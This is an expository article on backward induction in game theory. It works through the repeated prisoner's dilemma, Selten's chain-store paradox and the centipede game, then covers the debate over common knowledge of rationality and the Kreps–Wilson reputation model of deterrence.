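# How small departures from perfect rationality overturn backward induction

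## Backward induction and the three games that test it

Backward induction is a method for solving games that end after a limited number of moves. One starts with the last decision and works out what the player facing it would choose. One then takes that choice as settled and moves to the decision before it, and so on back to the first move. For noughts and crosses, a full analysis shows that each player can guarantee a draw. The method also solves chess in principle, but Osborne and Rubinstein note in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) that chess has far too many possible courses of play for any computer to carry it out.

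In a few very simple games, backward induction gives answers that are hard to believe. In the chain-store game, a store faces twenty would-be competitors, one after another, and never fights any of them. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, two people who will meet a hundred times never cooperate, though both would do well by cooperating. In the centipede game, two players who could build up a sum of money by taking turns end the game on the first turn. These solutions assume that the players are exactly rational and entirely certain of one another's rationality. A slight doubt about the store's rationality reverses the chain-store prediction in long games, as Dilmé and Kolb recount in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2025).

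### Strategies, equilibria and common knowledge

A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. A payoff is a number that measures how good the ending is for that player. When people play the same game repeatedly, the single game is the *stage game* and the number of rounds, N, is the *horizon*. In ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the stage game is rock-paper-scissors and N is 10. Unless stated otherwise, everyone knows N and sees all earlier moves, and a player who takes part in several rounds cares about the sum of their payoffs from those rounds.

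A *strategy*, unlike an everyday plan, names a move for every situation in which the player might have to act, including situations that the strategy itself rules out. "Stop at once, but go on if I get a second turn" is a strategy, even though a player who follows it never gets a second turn. The unused part matters because the other player, in deciding what to do, has to think about what would happen if the game did go on. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading that part of the strategy as the other player's belief about what would happen.

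A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is one, since a lone driver who switched to the right would risk a collision. The concept has a known weakness in games that unfold over time. A strategy only has to be optimal as judged from the start of the game, so an equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player making it would never want to carry out. Suppose a lender threatens to burn down both parties' houses if the borrower defaults. If the borrower believes this and pays, neither gains by changing strategy, and the lender loses nothing by making the threat because it never has to be carried out. But a lender who faced a default would rather keep their own house.

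In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The equilibrium in the burning-houses example fails this test. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in finite games where players move one at a time and see everything that has happened. Their proof uses the fact that a set of strategies is subgame perfect if no player, at any point in the game, can gain by changing only the move made there.

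The last concept is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When a teacher announces an exam date to the whole class, the date becomes common knowledge. If each pupil instead learns it from a private letter, each knows the date but cannot be sure that the others do. The usual analysis assumes that the rules, the payoffs and the players' rationality are all common knowledge.

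### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever the other player does, because it pays 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. If the game is played once, both players defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

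Suppose the same two people now play three rounds. In round 3, they cannot change what they earned in rounds 1 and 2, and they have no later round in which to reward or punish each other. Round 3 is therefore the stage game played once, and both defect whatever happened before. Both can foresee this in round 2. Cooperating in round 2 cannot bring about cooperation in round 3, so only the round 2 payoff is at stake. Defecting adds 1 to that payoff, so both defect. The same reasoning then applies to round 1. Each player ends with 0, whereas three rounds of cooperation would have given each of them 6.

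The same step applies in a game of N rounds. Suppose both players will defect in each of the last k rounds, whatever happened before. Those rounds will pay each player 0 whatever they do in the round just before them, and defecting in that earlier round still adds 1. Both therefore defect in the last k + 1 rounds as well, and repeating the step extends defection back to the first round. This is the *unravelling* of cooperation. Lengthening the game does not stop it and only increases the loss, so that with a hundred rounds each player gives up the 200 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

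Each extra round requires the players to know more about each other. To defect in the last round, a player needs only to be rational. To defect in the round before it by this argument, the player must also know that the other is rational, because otherwise the other's last move might depend on what happens now. One round earlier, the player must also know that the other knows the player is rational. A game of a hundred rounds requires ninety-nine such layers of knowledge, and common knowledge of rationality provides all of them.

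Every Nash equilibrium of this game, subgame perfect or not, leads to defection in every round. Suppose instead that someone cooperates at some point in equilibrium play, and consider the last round in which that happens. The player who cooperates there could gain 1 by defecting instead, and could then defect in every later round. In equilibrium both players defect in those later rounds, so this player was going to get 0 from each of them, and a player who defects never gets less than 0. The switch therefore raises that player's total payoff, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Equilibria can differ only in what the strategies prescribe after moves that nobody makes.

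The proof relies on 0 being the minmax payoff, the worst that one player can inflict on another who responds sensibly. The lecture notes *Notes for repeated games* give the general result: if every Nash equilibrium of the stage game gives all players their minmax payoff, then every round of every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game is an equilibrium of the stage game. Neither player can enforce cooperation because neither can threaten the other with a payoff below 0. People cooperate anyway, at least for a time. The abstract of *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) contrasts the result with the common finding that players in experiments achieve some cooperation.

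The argument also needs a last round that both players can foresee. Without one, the induction has no starting point, and infinitely repeated games often have a quite different set of Nash equilibria. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, found this sharp difference between finite and infinite games odd as a description of business. He thought a firm early in a very long but finite contest would behave much like a firm in an endless one.

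### The chain-store game

Selten's 1978 game has one chain store with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to stay out or open a shop. If one opens, the store can accept it or fight it with a price war that hurts both. Everyone learns the outcome in one town before the next competitor decides. Each competitor cares only about its own town, while the store cares about its total profit from all 20.

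In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) rewrote the payoffs in a form convenient for later work, with *a* greater than 1 and *b* between 0 and 1.

| In one town | Entrant, Selten | Store, Selten | Entrant, normalized | Store, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 | 0 | a |
| Entrant comes in, store accepts | 2 | 2 | b | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, store fights | 0 | 0 | b − 1 | −1 |

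Subtracting 2 from each of the store's payoffs and 1 from each of the entrant's, then halving them all, turns Selten's numbers into the case a = 3/2 and b = 1/2. If the entrant expects a fight with probability q, coming in is worth b − q on average, so b is the highest risk of a fight that an entrant will tolerate. The store gains a when a competitor stays away and loses 1 in each fight. Since a exceeds 1, deterring one entrant more than makes up for one fight.

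In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter. If the newcomer opens a shop, the store gets 2 by accepting and 0 by fighting, so it accepts. The newcomer foresees this and comes in, which gives it 2 instead of the 1 it would get by staying out. In the nineteenth town, fighting would lower the store's payoff by 2 and could not deter the twentieth competitor, who will come in regardless. The store therefore accepts there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty competitors come in, the store accepts every one, and it earns 40 in total. In the normalized version it earns 0, however many towns there are.

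This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, but there are many other Nash equilibria. In the simplest, which the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* mentions, the store would fight any entrant, so nobody enters. The store then collects 5 in every town and never has to fight. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, observe that for any set of towns, there is a Nash equilibrium in which competitors stay out of those towns and the store accepts entry in all the others. Such equilibria can exist because the threat of a fight can reduce an entrant's payoff from b to 0, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma has nothing comparable to lose. Every equilibrium in which a competitor stays out fails subgame perfection for the same reason the lender's threat does, because the store does better to accept a competitor once it has entered.

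The prediction therefore depends on the store being free to reconsider after entry. If it could commit in advance to fighting, its threat would be credible. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) also questioned the order of moves. He argued that since the store's decision matters only if the competitor enters, one can equally well let the store choose first, in secret, and the competitor second. He analysed this version using *sequential equilibrium*, a concept related to subgame perfection for games in which players cannot see everything. In a sequential equilibrium, each choice is best given the players' beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) wherever that rule applies. A competitor who believes that the store has already chosen to fight does best to stay out, and the store then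 loses nothing by its choice, so deterrence is a sequential equilibrium.

Trockel's change is ingenious, but it removes the moment after a new shop has opened when the store would have second thoughts. Anyone who thinks this moment is real will want to keep Selten's order of moves.

### The centipede game

Rosenthal's paper contains a third example, which later writers named after the shape of its diagram, a long body with a leg at each decision. Two players take turns, and each turn offers a choice between stopping the game and continuing. Osborne and Rubinstein give a short version in dollars. Both players start at 0. Whoever continues loses 1, and the other player gains 2. With three turns each, the possible endings are these:

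| The game ends when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at turn 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at turn 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at turn 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at turn 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 1 stops at turn 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops at turn 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

If both players keep continuing, each gains a dollar every two turns, but at each turn the mover does better by stopping than by continuing and having the other stop next. At turn 6, player 2 gets $4 by stopping and $3 by continuing, so she stops. Player 1 foresees this and stops at turn 5, taking $2 rather than $1. The same reasoning leads player 2 to stop at turn 4 ($3 rather than $2), player 1 at turn 3 ($1 rather than $0), and player 2 at turn 2 ($2 rather than $1). Player 1 therefore stops at turn 1, preferring $0 to a loss of $1. Both leave with nothing, although continuing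 at all six turns would have given them $3 each.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium alone yields this outcome. If the game stopped at a later turn, the player who moved just before that turn would have paid a dollar to continue and got nothing back, and would have done better to stop. If nobody ever stopped, player 2 would do better by stopping at turn 6. So in every Nash equilibrium player 1 stops at once. Player 2 must also intend to stop at turn 2, because otherwise player 1 would gain by going on. Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict what either player would do from turn 3 onward, but subgame perfection requires both to stop at every turn.

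The three predictions therefore differ in how much a doubter has to give up. Someone who doubts the chain-store result can keep Nash equilibrium and drop only the requirement that threats be worth carrying out. In the prisoner's dilemma and the centipede, dropping that requirement doesn't change the prediction, so a doubter must either reject Nash equilibrium as a guide to what people will do or argue that the players believe they are in a different game from the one on paper.

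### Why Selten called it a paradox

Selten accepted the induction as logically sound but still thought deterrence was better advice for anyone playing the store. Suppose the store plans to fight any competitor that enters in the first 17 towns and to accept entry in the last three. If this deters all 17 competitors, the store earns 91 instead of the 40 it would earn under the induction. If ten of the 17 enter anyway, it still earns 41. Trockel gives a similar case in which the store fights in the first seven towns and the next nine competitors stay out. The store has then earned 45 after 16 towns, more than the induction gives it in all 20.

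These calculations don't refute the induction, because they assume that fighting frightens later competitors. Perfectly rational competitors who know the store's payoffs learn nothing from a fight. Trockel says the store cannot persuade them that it is a predator, since they know that it is not. Selten objected that nobody would actually reason this way after watching one price war after another. Osborne and Rubinstein share Selten's unease when there are many towns. They find the subgame-perfect equilibrium appealing with only a few, but with many it requires a competitor who has seen the store fight repeatedly to remain certain that it will now give way.

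Selten introduced the game in a 1974 working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox*, where he wrote of a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He used the story as a convenient way to describe a game in which even well-informed players could not be expected to follow the theory, and he warned readers not to take it for a model of real retailing. A similar problem with the prisoner's dilemma was already familiar, but Selten thought it easier to explain away there. Two people who play many rounds together may come to care about how they treat each other, and then the original payoffs no longer reflect everything they want. He found this explanation less satisfactory for the chain store.

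Selten's own answer was a theory of limited rationality in which people can reach a decision on three levels. At the level of routine, they do what worked in past situations that look roughly similar. At the level of imagination, they picture how events might unfold under each choice, somewhat as a computer simulation would. At the level of reasoning, they consciously analyze explicit assumptions, as in backward induction. The levels may give different answers, and Selten held that people choose which one to follow by routine. A manager could therefore work through the backward induction for all twenty towns, find no error in it, and still start a price war in the first town.

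## The case for defecting from the first move, and the dispute over its premises

Selten's manager finds no error in the backward induction because the argument is valid, provided that the players know enough about one another. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, a game of perfect information ends exactly as backward induction predicts. In a game of perfect information, such as the chain-store game or the centipede, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The theorem does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players move at the same time, but the induction there relies on the same kind of knowledge.

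Aumann's critics accept the proof but dispute its premise, especially what that premise implies about players who have just seen a move the theorem rules out.

### What Aumann proved

Aumann starts from a set of possible states of the world, each of which fixes every player's strategy. A player usually cannot tell which state is actual. In this model, a player *knows* something if it is true in every state the player cannot rule out. Nobody can rule out the actual state, so whatever a player knows is true.

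Players know their own strategies. A player is rational at a given point if there is no other strategy that the player knows would yield a higher payoff from there on. This is a mild requirement, since a player who only suspects that another strategy would do better still counts as rational.

The proof follows the induction, and common knowledge of rationality supplies the layers of knowledge that the induction needs. The payoffs must have no ties that would leave a player indifferent at some step.

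Aumann's premise requires *substantive rationality*, which means being rational at every point where one might have to move, even a point that one knows play will not reach. In the chain-store game, the store must be one that would accept the eighteenth competitor even after fighting the first seventeen. Selten and others found this assumption very hard to believe of anyone.

### A proof that avoids hypothetical moves

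Three years later, Aumann (1998) showed in *On the Centipede Game* that a weaker premise is enough for the centipede. A player is *materially rational* if they choose rationally at every point that play actually reaches, whatever they would do at other points. If material rationality is common knowledge at the start, the first player still stops at once.

The proof is easiest to follow in the six-turn dollar game. Among all the courses of play compatible with the premise, there is a latest turn that any of them reaches. If it were turn 4, then in at least one of them player 1 continued at turn 3, although both players knew from the start that play would never get past turn 4. Player 1 therefore knew at turn 3 that player 2 was about to stop and leave him with $0, when he could have had $1 by stopping himself. Continuing was irrational, and the premise excludes irrational choices at turns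 that play reaches, so turn 4 cannot be the latest turn.

The same reasoning eliminates turns 2, 3, 5 and 6 as stopping points, since in each case the player who moved just before would have gained a dollar by stopping. Play also does not continue beyond turn 6, because player 2 does better to stop there. That leaves turn 1, since no one could have stopped earlier.

Backward induction relies on what would happen after a move, but here Aumann reasons from the turn before. The player at that turn knows the result of continuing and compares it with the fixed payoff he would get by stopping the game, so he never has to work out how an opponent would react to something unexpected.

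Material rationality is enough to produce the backward-induction outcome in the centipede game, but in few other games. Take the chain-store game with a single town, and suppose that the competitor stays out, knowing that the store would fight. Staying out is rational because it gives the competitor 1, whereas a fight would leave it with 0. The store is materially rational because it never has to decide anything. The rationality of both players can be common knowledge, and the competitor is still deterred. Ruling out this outcome requires the stronger premise that the store would be rational even at a point that play never reaches. Similarly, Nash equilibrium is enough to predict the outcome of the centipede game, but the chain-store prediction requires subgame perfection.

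Even in the centipede, the result depends on judging each choice by what the player knows when making it. Aumann gives a three-turn example in which Bob, who moves second, continues in two states that he cannot tell apart beforehand. In one, Ann continues at turn 1 and stops at turn 3. In the other, she stops at turn 1 but would have continued at turn 3. Before the game, Bob doesn't know that stopping would give him a higher payoff. Once his turn comes, he knows that Ann has continued and will stop next, so continuing is a mistake. *On the Dispensable Role of Time in Games of Perfect Information* (Samet, 2014) showed that one can state the same test without mentioning time. Bob knows from the outset that *if* his turn comes, stopping will give him a higher payoff.

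### What a surprising move would reveal

Suppose player 1 continues at turn 1 anyway. Player 2 then gets a turn that Aumann's premise rules out. Pacuit and Roy (2012) point out in *Epistemic Game Theory*, for a similar game, that she can conclude that player 1 has made a mistake, or that he has doubts about her rationality or beliefs. Either way, rationality is no longer common knowledge. She may then have good reason to continue, and if player 1 can foresee this, he may have had good reason to continue at turn 1. The argument that he must stop seems to depend on player 2 still believing that rationality is common knowledge after his move has disproved it.

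The economist Philip Reny developed this objection in several papers. Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that any player could consult for the rational decision, and considers whether it could ever recommend anything other than backward induction. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, shows that in a particular game of perfect information, rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible play. Reny argues that where that belief breaks down, it can be perfectly rational to depart from subgame-perfect play, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start.

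Binmore makes the complaint more directly in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. A rational player keeps to the predicted path because of what would happen if they left it. But leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore when deciding how to respond. Aumann insisted that his theorem implies nothing about what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that, in that case, it cannot explain why staying on the path is rational.

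Binmore favours a different equilibrium of the centipede, in which the first player stops but the second would sometimes have continued. In the dollar game, player 2 could decide turn 2 by tossing a fair coin. If player 1 continued, he would then be equally likely to lose $1 or to reach turn 3 and take $1, an average of $0, which is also what he gets by stopping. He stops, but continuing would have been just as rational. This equilibrium doesn't require player 2 to keep believing that player 1 is rational after he unexpectedly continues.

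Aumann maintained, in the 1995 paper and in an answer to Binmore a year later, that the premise does not refute itself. Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, explains how the premise survives in Aumann's model. The players know that even if somebody left the path, everyone would still play rationally from then on, and that this would still be common knowledge. Samet compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who is certain that he will never fall off his wall and that the king's men would put him back if he did. The comparison is unflattering, but it doesn't expose a contradiction. Aumann also offered his 1998 proof to avoid the issue entirely, since it doesn't refer to what anyone would do after an impossible move.

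The 1998 proof answers the charge of inconsistency, at least for the centipede, but not Binmore's complaint. If player 1 somehow knows that player 2 would continue at turn 2, stopping at once would be irrational, because he could continue and then take $1 at turn 3. But if he continues, the theorem implies that rationality was not common knowledge. Common knowledge of rationality therefore rules out such a player by limiting what player 1 can believe about turn 2, a turn that is never reached under that premise. The theorem does not show what a player who believes that player 2 would continue should do, or give him a reason to change his mind.

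### One conditional, read in two ways

A 1998 conference on rationality and knowledge held a round table on the subject. According to Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. Both were right, even though they appeared to be using the same definitions.

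Stalnaker's work on games starts from the observation, made in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (Stalnaker 1996), that deciding what to do means thinking about situations one knows will never arise. Substantive rationality involves such a thought, that a player would choose rationally at a given point if the player *were* to reach it. Halpern traces the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to this conditional. Aumann judges the choice by what the player knows now, while Stalnaker judges it by what the player would believe on getting there.

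A small game that Pacuit and Roy use brings out the difference. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop or continue. Their interests coincide completely, because both always get the same payoff:

| The game ends when | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 2 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 1 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

Under backward induction, Ann and Bob should both continue at every turn. Suppose Ann stops at turn 1, Bob would have stopped at turn 2, Ann would have continued at turn 3, and all of this is common knowledge. On Aumann's reading, Bob is irrational. He knows that Ann would continue at turn 3, so he would get 3 rather than 1 by continuing at turn 2.

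On Stalnaker's reading, we have to consider what Bob would believe if turn 2 came. Ann would have done something he had been sure she would not do, so he might no longer trust her to continue at turn 3. If she might stop there and leave them both with nothing, he can reasonably settle for 1. Ann knows that he would stop, so she is right to take 2 at the start. Both are rational in Stalnaker's sense, and this is common knowledge, yet each gets 1 less than in the outcome that is best for both. Doubt about an opponent's rationality could help players in a centipede game build up a sum of money, but here it leaves both worse off.

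Halpern's formal model accommodates both theorems. For each state and each point in the game, it specifies the closest state in which play reaches that point. The players' plans for the rest of the game stay the same, but their beliefs about one another may change. Stalnaker's result holds if a surprise can make a player consider possible some future behaviour they had ruled out. If surprises never do this, common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. In Aumann's model, beliefs about the rest of the game do not change.

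The disagreement is therefore about whether a surprise about someone's past should change what one expects of them in future. On a middle position, which Pacuit and Roy describe as the dominant view, players keep believing in one another's rationality for as long as what they have seen allows it, a policy called *strong belief*. If everyone is rational and strong belief in rationality is common, they reach the backward-induction outcome. A Bob who followed this policy would reason that Ann's giving up a sure 2 makes sense only if she is aiming for 3. He would continue, and so would she at turn 3. Stalnaker's Bob interprets her move less generously, which rationality alone does not rule out.

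### Certain at the start, and wrong

A rational person can be completely sure of something false. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, allows for this by replacing knowledge with *certainty*, where a player is certain of something if they give it probability 1. The players begin with common certainty of rationality, which is like common knowledge of rationality but with certainty in place of knowledge at every layer. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever it applies. It does not apply when something happens to which a player had given probability 0, and the player may then adopt any new belief that fits the moves so far.

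Ben-Porath illustrates this with a four-turn centipede game in which player 1 has unexpectedly continued. Player 2 may decide that he is irrational and chooses by tossing a coin, in which case continuing is worth 2.5 to her on average and stopping is worth 2. She may instead decide that he is rational but thinks she tosses a coin. She should then continue as well, because he will continue again. Or she may decide that he is rational and believes she is too, but was counting on her to mistake him for a coin-tosser. He will then stop at his next turn, so she should stop now. Every such explanation involves doubt about someone's rationality at some level, since Reny had shown that common certainty of rationality cannot persist after player 1 continues. Ben-Porath sees no good case for calling one explanation clearly more plausible than the rest.

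A rational player 1 can therefore continue at turn 1, hoping that player 2 will draw a conclusion that leads her to continue too. Common certainty of rationality holds when the game begins but is lost by turn 2.

Ben-Porath proves that the outcomes consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start are exactly those that players can produce with the strategies left after two steps. The first step deletes every weakly dominated strategy, which is one where some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. The second step repeatedly deletes strongly dominated strategies, where some alternative always does better. In both steps, the alternative may involve choosing at random between strategies.

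In the four-turn game, this excludes only play that reaches the final turn. In the six-turn dollar game, the same procedure excludes only play that reaches turn 6, so the players could reach turn 5 and leave with $2 each. Player 2's plan to continue at turn 4 survives because she may be certain beforehand that player 1 will stop at turn 1, in which case the plan costs her nothing.

Fighting in the chain-store game is also consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start. A competitor may begin certain that the store will never fight, then see it fight and conclude that it will fight again. A store that expects competitors to react this way has a good reason to fight.

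Much of this freedom comes from players being certain of things that are false. Ben-Porath shows that it shrinks if every player gives some probability to what the others are really doing and thinking, and if there is common certainty both of this and of which possibilities each player takes seriously. The outcome is then always that of a Nash equilibrium, so play in the centipede stops at the first turn, though deterrence remains possible in the chain-store game. Ben-Porath found no appealing assumptions that would single out backward induction without allowing for small slips in carrying out a strategy.

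In their survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul call common certainty of rationality the most natural assumption to make. That seems right if the aim is to describe players who form opinions about each other and can be mistaken, but Aumann's theorem concerns players who cannot be mistaken. When he extended the 1998 result to players who maximize expected payoffs, he warned that knowledge must still mean absolute certainty, and that belief with probability 1 is not enough.

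### How much the players must know

Backward induction requires less than common knowledge of rationality. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that it is enough for the player at each point to be rational and to know that those who move later are rational and have the same kind of knowledge about those who move after them. Nobody needs to know whether earlier moves were rational, and the apparent contradictions seem to come from assuming such knowledge. They also prove that no weaker condition on rationality and knowledge alone guarantees backward induction across all games with a given order of moves.

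Even this condition is demanding, because it requires a chain of knowledge as long as the game. According to Binmore, Aumann held that people find the theorem's conclusion strange in certain games because they don't appreciate how strong its assumptions are. Binmore moved closer to Aumann's position in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), arguing that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is interpreted suitably. They disagreed about whether relaxing the assumption slightly changes the outcome abruptly, but both thought the assumption was strong. In Selten's game with twenty towns, the chain can run through forty decisions, and the first competitor must know, with no possibility of error, that everyone after it will act rationally.

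## A small chance of a fierce opponent: deterrence in the chain-store game

Rosenthal doubted that anyone could be so certain of what other people will do. In the 1981 paper that introduced the centipede game, Rosenthal proposed that players assign probabilities to one another's later moves, as they would to chance events, and choose the move with the highest average payoff. They would still reason backward from the end, but without assuming that everyone will choose correctly.

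Suppose that player 1 can take a sum of money or leave the decision to player 2. Player 2 can then either give both players nothing or give player 1 $1 million and herself $1. Backward induction implies that player 1 should refuse any sum below $1 million, because player 2 prefers a dollar to nothing. Most of the people Rosenthal asked would have settled for less, even when he described player 2 as a very sensible person who would remain anonymous. Player 2 might make a mistake, decide that a dollar isn't worth the effort of thinking, or have a different idea of what is rational.

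Small doubts of this sort can grow as the induction moves backward through a centipede game. Rosenthal supposes that players are more likely to choose correctly when more is at stake. In his example, the last player has one unit at stake and stops with probability 0.9. The player before her can stop and get 8, or continue and get 7 if the last player stops and 10 if she doesn't. Continuing is worth 7.3 on average, so only 0.7 is at stake, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. One turn earlier, it falls to about 0.64. The players become certain to continue before the induction gets back to the first turn.

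Rosenthal expected doubts to build up in the same way in the chain-store game, keeping most competitors out, but he left out the details, and his argument has a gap. With Selten's payoffs, the store earns 2 more by accepting a competitor than by fighting it. Doubts about later towns don't give it a reason to fight unless a fight in one town makes later competitors more afraid of a fight in theirs. Rosenthal also acknowledged that he had not explained where the probabilities come from.

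### A store that might prefer to fight

A year later, Kreps and Wilson supplied the missing connection between towns with a model in which the store may be one of two types. With prior probability δ, it is *strong* and gets 0 from fighting a competitor and −1 from accepting one, so it prefers to fight even when it has nobody left to deter. Otherwise it is *ordinary* and has the normalized payoffs given earlier, 0 from accepting and −1 from fighting. The store knows its type, but the competitors know only δ and what happened in earlier towns. The store's *reputation*, p, is the probability they currently give to its being strong.

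Competitors can now treat a fight as evidence of what the store will do next. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, says the purpose of such uncertainty is to connect a player's past behaviour to what others expect of that player in future.

The uncertainty also makes surprising moves much easier to interpret. In Selten's game, an early fight should never happen, so Aumann's critics could dispute what a competitor should conclude from one. Here, competitors can explain a fight by the possibility that the store is strong, and they can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely that is.

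Subgame perfection is too weak a test for this game. A competitor does not know which type of store it faces, so its best choice depends on its beliefs, and its decision does not begin a self-contained game that one could solve separately. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore introduced sequential equilibrium, which covers beliefs as well as strategies. Here, the beliefs are the store's reputation, which starts at δ and which competitors revise by Bayes' rule whenever it applies. Each competitor's choice must be best given the current reputation, and the store's choice after any entry must be best for the rest of the game. Both requirements hold even in situations that would never arise in equilibrium, so empty threats still do not deter entry.

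### Working back from the last town

Let n be the number of competitors left, including the one about to decide. When n is 1, an ordinary store accepts entry and a strong one fights. The last competitor therefore expects a fight with probability p, and enters if p is below b, the highest risk of a fight it will tolerate.

Now suppose two competitors are left and the first enters. If p is above b, an ordinary store fights. A strong store would also have fought, so the last competitor learns nothing from the fight. The store's reputation stays at p, which is high enough to keep that competitor out. The store loses 1 by fighting and then gains a, which is more than 1.

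If p is below b, an ordinary store can neither always fight nor always accept in equilibrium. If competitors expected it always to fight, a fight would leave its reputation at p, so the last competitor would still enter and the store would have lost 1 without deterring it. If they expected it always to accept, a fight would convince them that it was strong, so an ordinary store would want to fight. In equilibrium, it therefore fights just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation to exactly b. The last competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a. This makes the ordinary store indifferent between fighting and accepting, since a fight costs 1 and gives it a 1/a chance of gaining a.

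The same reasoning works for any n greater than 1. If p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, an ordinary store always fights. If p is lower, it fights with probability

f = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / [(1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹].

Since a strong store always fights, the overall probability of a fight is p + (1 − p)f, which simplifies to p/bⁿ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, the store's reputation after a fight is p, the probability that it is strong and fights, divided by this overall probability. The result is bⁿ⁻¹, the level at which the next competitor is indifferent.

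The competitor therefore enters if the risk of a fight, p/bⁿ⁻¹, is below b, which means that p is below bⁿ. It stays out if p is above bⁿ, and at equality it stays out with probability 1/a. Because b is less than 1, this cut-off is lower when more competitors are still to come, and a weak reputation deters entry early in the game but not near the end.

A store that accepts even one competitor loses its reputation completely, because everyone then knows that it is ordinary. Selten's induction applies to the remaining towns, so all the later competitors enter.

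### Twenty towns and a one-in-ten doubt

Kreps and Wilson illustrate the equilibrium with δ = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Selten's own payoffs give b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, so the example also describes his twenty towns if competitors think there is one chance in ten that the store likes to fight. While its reputation stays at 0.1, the situation is as follows:

| Competitors left | Reputation needed to deter entry | Chance that an ordinary store would fight | Overall chance of a fight | The competitor |
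|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | about 0.03 or less | 1 | 1 | stays out |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 7/9 | 0.8 | stays out |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 0.4 | enters |

The first seventeen competitors stay out. The eighteenth, one of the last three, enters because the chance of a fight is 0.4, and it will enter whenever that chance is below 0.5. If the store accepts the entry, its reputation falls to zero and the last two competitors enter unopposed. If it fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

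At a reputation of 0.25, the nineteenth competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. With a = 1.5, it stays out with probability 2/3. If it stays out, the twentieth competitor learns nothing new and enters, since 0.25 is below the 0.5 needed to deter it. If the nineteenth enters, an ordinary store again fights with probability 1/3. The overall chance of a fight is 0.5, and a fight raises the reputation to 0.5. The twentieth competitor is then indifferent too, and stays out with probability 2/3. If it enters, an ordinary store accepts the entry.

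In Selten's original units, an ordinary store expects to earn 91 over the twenty towns, the same as his plan would earn if it deterred the first seventeen competitors. Selten had no equilibrium to support that plan, but one exists when competitors see a one-in-ten chance that the store is fierce.

The store deters the first seventeen competitors without fighting a price war. Selten had imagined that competitors would become frightened after watching the store fight, but here they stay out from the start, and the store's reputation, the probability that competitors assign to its being fierce, is still 0.1 when the eighteenth enters.

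### Why one chance in a thousand is enough

With b = 0.5, the cut-off halves for every extra competitor. When ten are left, it is 1/1,024, so a reputation of one in a thousand is just enough to deter entry. With that reputation and more than ten competitors left, an ordinary store would be certain to fight. For a fixed number of towns, the prior can still be too small to deter entry. In Selten's game with twenty towns, the first competitor enters if δ is below about one in a million.

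Competitors stay out mainly because they expect even an ordinary store to fight to avoid being recognized as ordinary. The chance of facing a strong store does little to deter them by itself, because they think it is very small. If an ordinary store accepted a competitor, it would lose the profit from all the towns where competitors would otherwise have stayed out. When many towns remain, that loss is far greater than the cost of one fight.

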